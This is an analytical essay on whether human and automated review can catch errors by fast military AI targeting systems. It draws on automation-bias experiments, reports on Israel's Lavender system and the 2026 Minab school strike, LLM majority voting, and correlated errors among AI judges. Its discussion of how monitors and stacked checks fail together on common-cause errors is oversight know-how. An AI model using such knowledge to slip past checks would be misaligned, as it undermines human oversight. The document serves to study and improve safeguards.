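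In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at how often people switched to follow wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. After adjusting for age, sex, AI knowledge and performance in practice rounds, they estimated that cadets did so 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. These rates are close to the 10% and 20% in the example at the start of this section. If reviewers went from behaving like the cadets to behaving like the comparison group, that alone would cancel a halving of the system's error rate.

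The 8.3% leaves out cadets whose first answer already matched the AI's wrong answer, because they had nothing to switch. It is therefore not quite the share of wrong advice that gets through, since a staff officer who makes the same mistake as the software doesn't catch it either.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that people ignore good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure looks too high. They analysed 1,592 trials from the public and 516 from the cadets, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which people got AI advice (about 1,580 and 520). The trials therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's first answer, and participants who kept that answer did not reject advice. The true rejection rate is probably much lower, but it can't be calculated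 from the published totals.

There are other reasons for caution about the cadets' advantage. They volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They took the test three years after the public did. They also got 77% right in the untimed practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, who did little better than guessing. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but it can't show that military training caused the difference.

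In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), people were far more willing to defer to a machine. Participants in a simulated drone operation saw eight pictures of places flash by for about two thirds of a second each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

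| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot said that it was fallible. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people strongly overtrust unreliable AI. That may be too harsh, because participants never learned whether an answer was right, and most were unsure of what they had seen. Someone who is barely more than half confident has good reason to listen to a second observer who seems competent. The participants' mistake was to treat the robot as competent, and the experiment gave them few ways to find out that it wasn't. Many intelligence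 reviewers are in the same position, because they never learn whether the person in a destroyed house was a fighter.

None of these experiments closely resembles the review of a good military system. In all three, the advice was wrong about half the time, so neither the low-prevalence effect nor the trust that comes from long reliability could develop. Participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, which probably helped them resist bad advice, while officers usually see the machine's label first. Both differences suggest that real reviewers might catch fewer errors. But real reviewers also have more training, more information and sometimes much more than ten seconds.

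By contrast, in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military personnel's ethical decisions, participants who received advice from a robot often questioned its grasp of morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. This may be partly because the decisions were ethical ones, since people who distrust a machine's morals may still trust it to recognise a tank. People who follow a machine blindly are also unlikely to describe themselves that way.

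### Lavender and the twenty-second review

In Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for *+972* and the Hebrew site Local Call, six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender, a system that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad in the early weeks of the war. According to the passage that Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) reproduces, the army did not require officers to check why the system had marked someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. Officers did this although they knew about 10% of the markings were errors.

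If both numbers are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. The review could catch women the software had mistaken for male fighters, but it had almost no chance of catching a man marked by mistake, however attentive the officer was. Nobody has published how many of the 3,700 the military attacked.

The evidence is weaker than retellings suggest. The 20-second figure is one officer's description of their own habit, but +972 Magazine's later article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. The 10% figure comes from an internal assessment that the officers described, not an independent audit, according to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that nobody can fully judge these claims unless the military opens its systems to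 outsiders.

The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejects the account. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The IDF and the officers disagree about what Lavender is, but their accounts of the review could both be true, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. The IDF did not say in its response how long a review took or how many targets analysts rejected, and those two numbers would do most to settle how thorough the reviews were.

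Later reporting supports the officers' description of the software. The NZ Herald reports that Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, explains in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that the military can choose a threshold and treat everyone above it as a target. Whoever sets the threshold therefore affects both the number of decisions and the error rate before any reviewer sees a name.

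The officers' own account of Lavender suggests that they were following orders not to check, rather than showing automation bias. Kahn and colleagues make a similar distinction, and in a footnote they call the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds "likely incorrect". Citing the Washington Post, they attribute the outcome to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If that is right, training reviewers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

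Even with 37,000 names, the reviews could have been longer. At 20 seconds each, they take about 206 hours. At 10 minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, which 26 analysts could finish in a month of eight-hour days. A large army could have found 26 analysts if it had considered the reviews important, though whether they could have learned something useful in 10 minutes depends on the evidence they had.

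An approval that catches few errors may still serve a purpose. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. An approval can also mislead people further up the chain, because a senior commander who takes it as proof that someone checked the decision has less reason to check it again. The NZ Herald reports that several Israeli officers had long worried that machine learning sped up decisions while hiding flaws, and that reports to senior leaders didn't indicate how the intelligence had been derived. The officers who read the report on the Chinese ship in 2026 had the same problem.

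### When reviewers make things worse

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overruling correct decisions, which the formula for uncorrected errors does not account for. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

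If a system gets a share p of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer catches a share c of those errors but wrongly overturns a share f of the correct decisions, then p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f of the decisions are wrong after review. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overturns 1% of correct decisions would lower a 2% error rate to about 1.4%, but would raise a 0.2% error rate to about 1%. At a 0.2% error rate, a reviewer with this catch rate reduces errors only if they wrongly overturn fewer than about one in 600 correct decisions.

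*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern across 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were largest in decision-making tasks. Where people were better than the AI, adding AI usually improved the result, but where the AI was better, adding people usually made it worse. This is the best evidence against assuming that a human in the loop always adds safety, and it will apply to more tasks as AI improves.

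These experiments don't show that armed forces should remove the reviewer. Most of them measured average accuracy, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still stop the rare error that would have started a war, as Stanislav Petrov may have done in 1983. If reviewers can only veto attacks, their mistakes lead to a missed target or a delay, which rarely escalates a conflict. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, could override a correct "civilian" label and attack. A rule that lets reviewers veto an attack, but requires fresh evidence before they override a "civilian" label, would keep most of the reduction in escalation risk and avoid the most dangerous errors that people add.

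Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less willing to change their minds after first judging a place to be civilian than after judging it hostile. Missile defence is a harder case, because a crew that wrongly vetoes an interception may lose its ship.

### Whether training can raise the catch rate

Kahn and colleagues' results for cadets offer some hope that training helps. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Calibrated trust should respond to testing in this way, although there may be no honest description of how well a system performs in a crisis. The cadets were also more worried about AI than the public was and less inclined to think it more accurate than people, but more enthusiastic about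 its benefits.

Changing the procedure may work better than telling people to be careful. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making reviewers think for a set time before they see a recommendation, or showing it only when they ask for it. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. These measures slow decisions, so a staff that adopted an AI system to decide faster may not want its officers to work out every answer themselves first. It could still require this for the few decisions that might escalate a conflict.

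Supervisors could also put known errors into the reviewers' queue, as Wolfe and colleagues did with their bursts of frequent targets. The system in the earlier comparison makes about four errors in its 2,000 decisions a day. If supervisors added 100 wrong decisions a day, errors would make up about 5% of what reviewers see, and reviewers would have 5% more work. Supervisors would also learn what share of the added errors reviewers catch, a rate that armed forces do not publish and may not know. If reviewers stopped 60 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate on errors of that kind would be about 50% to 70%.

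The planted errors would have to resemble real ones. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiments, the bursts also produced more false alarms, so reviewers would probably reject more correct decisions too. Supervisors would have to remove every planted error that reviewers missed before anyone acted on it, which gets harder the faster the system passes on approved decisions.

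## Whether faster systems also find and reverse their own errors faster

Software could take over much of the reviewing that people do badly because they tire and lose focus when errors are rare. If it can find and reverse mistakes as quickly as it makes them, a higher tempo need not leave fewer chances to correct them.

### The case for fast correction

The argument assumes that software can check every decision, check each one many times, and undo a mistake immediately.

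In the earlier comparison, three checks on each of the system's 2,000 daily decisions would take people 200 hours. A language model that needs ten seconds per check would finish the same 6,000 checks in about 17 hours, and 100 copies running in parallel would finish them in ten minutes.

In theory, repeated checks can also catch almost every error. If each check caught 80% of errors, ten independent checks would miss about one error in ten million. At four errors a day, one would get through about every 6,700 years.

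The speed of reversal matters most when the deadline is random. In the earlier example, a tenfold speedup with checks at the old rate raised uncorrected errors per hour 36-fold. With the same error rate per decision, checking each decision about 120 times as often as before would bring uncorrected errors per hour back to their old level. A two-minute review would then have to take about one second, and software can do many kinds of review that fast.

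A faster system that also finds and reverses its own errors faster might be safer even without being more accurate. But this depends on evidence of the mistake already being available, the act being reversible, and the checks not all failing on the same errors.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested how far repetition can go. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that tried to solve the whole puzzle in one go usually failed with more than about eight disks.

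The MAKER system made a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. MAKER repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), because the model's reasoning had usually gone wrong in those cases. It completed all the moves without a mistake.

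If each answer is wrong with probability p, then in the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree, the wrong answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)³), which is close to p³ when p is small. The researchers measured an error rate of roughly 0.1% for answers of normal length. Without voting, that rate would produce about 1,000 wrong moves. With voting, a wrong answer would win about once in a billion moves, so the chance of even one error in the whole puzzle would be about 0.1%.

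MAKER needed at least three answers per move, or more than three million calls in total, but the calls for one move can run at the same time, so voting adds little delay. The lead an answer needs to win also grows slowly with the number of moves. At the same error rate, a puzzle with a billion moves would need a lead of four votes instead of three. The researchers estimated that using a small model instead of a more advanced one saved thousands of dollars.

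However, the conditions were much narrower than those a military staff faces. The prompt contained the right strategy, and *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the achievement as the execution of a known plan. The prompt also gave the exact position of every disk, so the model always had the information it needed to determine the right move. An analyst with an ambiguous cargo manifest has neither advantage. The model also faced no opponent who could move the disks.

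The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which the researchers checked in two ways. They first ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is limited evidence, because at an error rate of about 0.1% each run would contain only about ten wrong moves, and finding no repeats among ten is compatible with a true repeat rate of up to about a quarter.

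The full puzzle was a better test, and its errors were not fully independent. If they had been, the first two answers would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. When the researchers included long and badly formatted answers, both were wrong on far more moves than that, and discarding those answers removed only some of the repeats. One move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that the researchers reproduce for this move, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and so mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2.

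MAKER eventually got this move right because the correct answer was still the most common one. Voting makes things worse when a wrong answer is the most common. If the model gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time for some input, that answer would be the first to reach a three-vote lead 77% of the time.

### Waiting for evidence

Voting among several outputs catches mistakes in processing an input. If the input itself is wrong, every vote starts from the same mistake, and somebody has to find new evidence. That may mean waiting for a satellite to pass over a building again, a patrol to reach a wreck, or a foreign government to answer a question. Faster software shortens only the time it takes to discover the error once the evidence arrives.

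Suppose that new evidence takes an hour to arrive and that a staff needs another hour to study it. If errors become irreversible at random times, after an hour on average, 86% will be irreversible before the staff finds them. Software that studied the evidence instantly would reduce this to 63%. To reduce it further, the staff would have to get the evidence sooner or delay the act.

The evidence needed to detect some errors already exists. A program can compare a target's coordinates with a map, or find that two databases describe the same building differently, in less than a second. Machine checking should help most with these errors, because the delay comes from people not having time to look.

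Repeated checks also stop more correct decisions. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 1% of correct decisions, and one rejection is enough to stop a decision, then each day they will stop about 59 correct decisions while catching nearly all of the system's four errors. Ten such checks would stop about 190. Staff could review the rejected decisions, but this would bring back some of the delay that machine checking was supposed to remove. Stopping a decision only when a majority of the checks reject it would reduce wrong rejections, but errors that most checks miss would get through.

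### Undoing mistakes in software

Software development should be one of the easiest places to correct errors quickly, because a team can often reverse a bad change within minutes. Many engineers believe that teams should release small changes often, and that doing so improves both speed and safety, because a small change is easy to trace and undo when it causes a fault.

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software teams about how fast they deliver changes, how often those changes fail and how quickly the teams recover. According to dxcoach's *AI Impact Brief*, a marketing page, DORA's earlier results estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% drop in delivery speed and a 7.2% drop in stability. The suspected cause was that AI made each change larger, which would undermine the engineers' argument because it depends on small changes. At the company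 described above, AI-written changes were also typically about 60% longer than the others.

The next survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025, when almost all respondents used AI. Delivery was now faster with AI, the reverse of the previous year's result, but cusy's *DORA Report 2025* notes that instability still rose. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI improved throughput "often at the cost of stability". Harvey, who works on the programme, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second. If Harvey is right, stability may improve later. Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls AI an amplifier of the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of badly run ones.

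*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a personal blog post, quotes figures from a 2026 DORA report on the financial return from AI. Incidents per pull request rose 242%, monthly incidents rose nearly 60%, and the share of changes that fail rose from 5% to 6% in the report's model. The first two figures can't describe the same teams. If incidents per pull request were 3.4 times as high and total incidents only 1.6 times as high, the number of pull requests would have more than halved, yet the post also says that teams completed more work. The two figures probably come from different samples, so it would be unwise to rely on their exact size.

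The modelled failure rate is more useful because readers can use it to calculate how much faster recovery would have to be to offset the extra failures. A team that doubles its releases while its failure rate rises from 5% to 6% has 2.4 times as many failures. To keep its total time in a failed state the same, it would have to recover from each failure 2.4 times as fast, for example in 25 minutes instead of an hour.

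Surveys of this kind show correlations and can't prove that AI caused the instability. Teams may also accept more failures because failures are easy to undo, which would be sensible for a shopping website. But if software teams became less stable as they sped up, despite having excellent tools for reversing changes, faster decisions alone may not help armed forces correct errors faster. A wrong label in a database or a wrongly blocked connection can be as easy to reverse as a software change, but a missile strike cannot be reversed.

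### Checks that fail on the same errors

Several checks on a decision catch fewer errors if they tend to fail together, and evidence from language models suggests that they often do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. This comparison somewhat understates the value of voting, because weak models had the same vote as strong ones and nobody would have known in advance which model was best. The 87% figure is clearer evidence of shared mistakes because it doesn't depend on that comparison.

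Models that grade other systems' work have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten such judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They calculate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The usual formula for averaging correlated measurements, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation, gives the same result. It also implies that any number of judges with this correlation would provide at most about as much information as five independent ones.

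Buying the checker from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlation among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge and found that both kinds made errors in the same places, even when the researchers switched to each vendor's more advanced version. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders or unwritten conventions they followed, and the paper can't separate the possible causes.

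*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or use the same base architecture. This matters for whether accuracy can offset speed because, as models improve, each makes fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may be ones that other models would also make.

In engineering, a *common-cause failure* is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. Let β be the share of errors that every check misses because of such a fault, and suppose that the checks catch the other errors independently, as before. The surviving share is then β + (1 − β)(1 − c)^k, which never falls below β, however large k is.

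In the earlier comparison, the staff made two errors a day and had two checks, while the system made four errors a day and had three. Each check caught 80% of errors. If β is 0.1, the share of the staff's errors that survive the checks is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04, or 13.6%, which leaves 0.27 uncorrected errors a day. The system's share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7%, which leaves 0.43. The system therefore leaves more uncorrected errors than the staff, although it left less than half as many without common causes. The table gives uncorrected errors per day for several values of β.

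| β | Staff, 2 checks | System, 3 checks | System, 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.03 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The system with three checks loses its advantage once β exceeds about 2.3%. Above about 3.8%, it could not match the staff even with unlimited checks, unless it also made fewer errors. With a low enough error rate, it could still outperform them. At a β of 10%, lowering its error rate from 0.2% to about 0.13% would be enough to match the staff.

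The 10% is only an illustration, because nobody has published a value of β for any military review process. β may also differ between people and machines. If every officer on the staff relies on the same database, the staff's β could be higher than the system's. If the system's β were 10%, the staff would do worse than the system once its own β exceeded about 18%.

When there are many checks, the number of uncorrected errors is close to N × p × β. Halving the error rate therefore doesn't reduce that number if β doubles. To reduce β, a staff needs a check that uses different evidence, since another program that reads the same records will usually inherit their faults.

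### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which carries Bloomberg reporting. In March, Livingstone reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that UN and Iranian officials put the deaths at 168 or more.

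The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. But the main US military intelligence database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

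At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded remarks about them in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the targeting database, so the remarks never reached the people who chose targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that reviewers looked at the site several times over the years, but nobody updated its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Targeting officials also used satellite pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

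Before a strike, a proposed target normally passes through analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Any of them might have caught the error, but they all wrongly believed the site was military. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's account, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage. A lawyer in that position can correctly judge that a Revolutionary Guard base is a legal target and still approve an attack on a school. In terms of the formula, the outdated entry was a common cause, so adding more reviewers who trusted it would not have helped.

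The reports also say that no one on the civilian-harm team at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, leaving one of the team's ten members. The team usually maps the civilian surroundings of a target, so a review might have brought in new evidence, though officials told Bloomberg it was unclear whether this would have raised doubts about the school. With the Maven Smart System, preparing target lists took several minutes instead of the hours staff had needed in earlier conflicts, and planners were under pressure to finish more than 1,000 targets.

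Three sources told CNN for a July report that the target-development platform contained alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, a machine check worked and people overrode it. That would differ from a common-cause failure, because evidence of the problem reached someone with the power to act on it. Both failures may have occurred, since a warning that an entry is old doesn't show that the building is now a school.

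### Whether people or AI were at fault

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI, but The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officials considered new technology an unlikely cause and thought the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error in wartime. A Washington Post report from the same day, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also pointed to an intelligence error on the target list.

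Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further and argued that AI would probably not have made this error. He wrote that a program could have compared old and new satellite pictures or searched the internet, where even a list of Iranian businesses included the school. This is a reasonable argument about what software could do, but it doesn't show what the software in use did, because the military already had an AI-supported system and still hit the school.

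Bloomberg's later reporting brought AI back into the explanation. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the data, but said users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

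These accounts are partly compatible. People created the wrong entry and failed to correct it for years, long before Maven became central to US targeting. But staff who believe the software checks for old data have less reason to check for it themselves, so a tool can weaken a safeguard without producing any wrong output. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. That is a fair judgement of responsibility, but it doesn't explain why so many people failed to verify the intelligence.

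The accounts also disagree about what Anthropic's Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributed. The Decoder repeats reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times wrote that it does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. Minab was a fixed site already in the US database, so the error didn't depend on which account is right. The difference would matter for explaining how the site rose to the first day's list and whether anyone asked the model to look for reasons not to strike.

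### What the inquiry has not settled

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, officials told Bloomberg, and a preliminary review reached the same conclusion by early March. The full inquiry began that month. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN) reports that the military delayed a review of the intelligence behind the strike. On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In late September officials said that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said that the incident was still under investigation. UN investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime and that the US failure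 to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

The military therefore detected the error quickly after the strike but was slow to correct it publicly. It could in principle have apologised, compensated families and reassured other governments within days. Political decisions set the pace of these steps, and faster software would not have sped them up.

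Because the report is missing, nobody outside the inquiry can tell how many of the available checks took place, which matters for estimating k and β. In this case, it is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional step in US doctrine that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Albergotti's sources also did not know whether anyone had requested an automated comparison of old and recent pictures.

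It would be even more useful to know how many other targets rested on entries as old as this one. Investigators could compare every entry on the first day's list with recent pictures, count the outdated ones, and see how many of those had passed every review. Minab is known because the missiles killed children in a building that was visibly a school. An outdated entry for an empty warehouse would probably have gone unnoticed.

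### Automated re-checks after Minab

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for facts that would rule it out and inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. There is no published figure for how many errors they catch or miss, or how many valid targets they flag by mistake.

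Which errors the new functions can find depends on which records they read. If they examine only the main database, they can find contradictions within an entry but not a change that nobody entered. Maven combines more than 150 data sources, so the re-check may well use independent evidence, but it has not been reported whether those sources now include the system that held the 2019 remarks. At the time of The Decoder's article, at least two intelligence databases had never been linked to the main one.

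Some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps. This could lower β considerably, because the people who add a school to a public map work separately from military analysts and don't copy their mistakes. An opponent could exploit this check by marking a base as a school, so a match should send the target to a person for review instead of removing it automatically.

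Software could also make this kind of comparison quickly, looking up 1,000 targets within minutes. If it flagged 5% of them and each flagged target took an analyst two hours, the extra work would take 100 hours, or about a day for ten analysts working in shifts. Delaying 50 targets by a day would matter little in most campaigns, though it might matter to planners who hope to paralyse an opponent on the first morning.

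CNN's account suggests that better warnings may change little if officials can dismiss them because they are in a hurry. The Pentagon could require a flagged target to stay off the list until a named person has looked at recent evidence and recorded a reason for restoring it. It could also test the re-check before relying on it, by running it on the February target list and counting how many of the outdated entries, including the one for Minab, it finds.

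## Irreversible actions and the time left to undo an error

Suppose that two automated systems each make 2,000 decisions a day and get 0.2% of them wrong, so each makes four errors a day. Operators can recall any of system A's actions for up to an hour, and they always find an error within that hour, but they can't recall any of system B's actions. A therefore leaves no uncorrected errors, while B leaves four a day. If both systems double their tempo, A still leaves none and B leaves eight, so the extra speed raises the risk of escalation only for B.

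This result assumes that a recalled act has no lasting effects, but an opponent may see the act and respond before the recall. If the opponent notices a quarter of A's mistaken acts before recall and responds to one in ten of those, A provokes a response every ten days on average. If the opponent notices all of B's errors and responds to one in ten, B provokes one every two and a half days. Recall cuts the risk of a response to a quarter, but that risk still doubles when the tempo doubles.

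Governments can respond to acts the other side has already undone. On 9 November 1979 the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, mistook simulated data for a Soviet attack, and US forces briefly prepared for war. UPI (2019) reports that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev later scolded President Carter for the "tremendous danger" of the error.

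A protest did no harm, but in a crisis a country may respond to an alert with an alert of its own. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US and Soviet forces were on raised alert for virtually the same 30 days, according to Barrett and colleagues. Either side could have stood its forces down at any time, but each side's alert probably gave the other a reason to keep its own.

### Physical and political irreversibility

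An act is *physically irreversible* once nobody can undo its material effects, as when a missile has landed. It is *politically irreversible* once others have reacted in a way that the actor can't take back. A leader can withdraw a public threat but can't make people forget it, and an opponent who has begun to mobilise in response to an act may not believe it was a mistake. An act can be irreversible in one way but not the other. When a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the loss was physically irreversible, but Britain did not retaliate.

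The table ranks five acts by how long they typically leave before either kind of deadline passes, longest first. The times are rough.

| Act | Time to undo it physically | When the opponent may react |
|---|---|---|
| Intruding into a network to gather information | Days or months, while the intruders can still withdraw | On discovering the intrusion |
| Sending a bomber towards a target | Hours, until it releases its weapons | When radar detects it |
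| Boarding a ship | Hours of preparation, until the boarding party is on deck | When the ship's crew or navy sees the party coming |
| Locking a fire-control radar onto an aircraft | Any time, by switching off the radar | Within seconds, when the pilot gets a warning |
| Launching a ballistic missile | None | Within minutes, when satellites or radars detect it |

A radar lock, which tracks a target so that a weapon can hit it, does no damage, and the operator can switch it off. But the pilot being tracked may have only seconds to decide whether a missile is on its way. A bomber can do far more damage, but commanders have hours to recall it.

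How reversible a network intrusion is depends on what the intruder touches. According to the appendix by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat such a failure as a sign of attack. They add that Russian doctrine could regard an attack on key parts of the early-warning system as the start of a first strike. If an automated tool disabled an early-warning sensor by mistake and restored it ten minutes later, it would do no permanent damage, but the other side might spend those ten minutes preparing to launch.

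### Why it can pay to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversible choices deserve extra caution. Suppose a government is unsure how much people will value a wild valley in future, and expects to learn more. It can preserve the valley now and build there later, but it can't restore the valley after building. Comparing today's best estimates of the benefits of building and preserving undervalues preservation, because it ignores the chance to use what the government will learn. The value of that chance is called *option value*. Henry showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose the irreversible course too often.

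The same reasoning applies to a strike. Suppose a staff finds what looks like a missile launcher, with a 10% chance that it is harmless. Destroying a launcher gains 100 units, and destroying something harmless loses 100. Striking at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, or 80 units on average. If waiting an hour would reveal what the object is, the staff could strike only if it is a launcher, which is worth 0.9 × 100, or 90 units on average. The extra 10 units are the chance of error times the loss it would cause. Waiting is still better if the chance that a launcher drives away during that hour is below about 11%.

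A lower error rate makes waiting less valuable. If the chance of error is 1%, waiting is better only if the chance of losing the launcher is below about 1%. A commander who trusts an accurate system is therefore right to wait less, provided that a mistake costs only 100 units. If a mistake could start a war and cost 10,000 units, an immediate strike would be worth −1 even at a 1% error rate, while waiting could be worth up to 99.

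The argument for waiting is weaker when waiting can also have irreversible consequences. A valley remains while a government decides, but an opponent can use the time to strike. Suppose the launcher might fire during the hour, causing a loss of 500 units, and would not be worth attacking afterwards. At the original 10% error rate, waiting is then better only if the chance of it firing is below about 2%.

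Nuclear planners face an extreme version of this problem. *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (Cartwright and Dvorkin, 2015) describes pressures to "use or lose" nuclear forces in a crisis. Leaders who wait for better evidence may lose the weapons and communications they would need to respond, but launching on weak evidence may start the war they feared.

### How the United States sorts nuclear alarms

Nuclear warning provides the best evidence on irreversible decisions, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile and some of the false alarms are well documented. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a US Senate report, describes the American system, in which satellites detected the heat of a missile's exhaust shortly after launch and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes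 to arrive. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physical effects, so a fire or a reflection that fools a satellite is unlikely to fool a radar.

Officers evaluate a suspicious signal in a *missile display conference*. If the threat seems possible, they call a *threat assessment conference*, which brings in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If the threat persists, a *missile attack conference* brings in the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 display conferences about possible threats to North America, plus 3,703 routine ones. Only four threat assessment conferences followed, and nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

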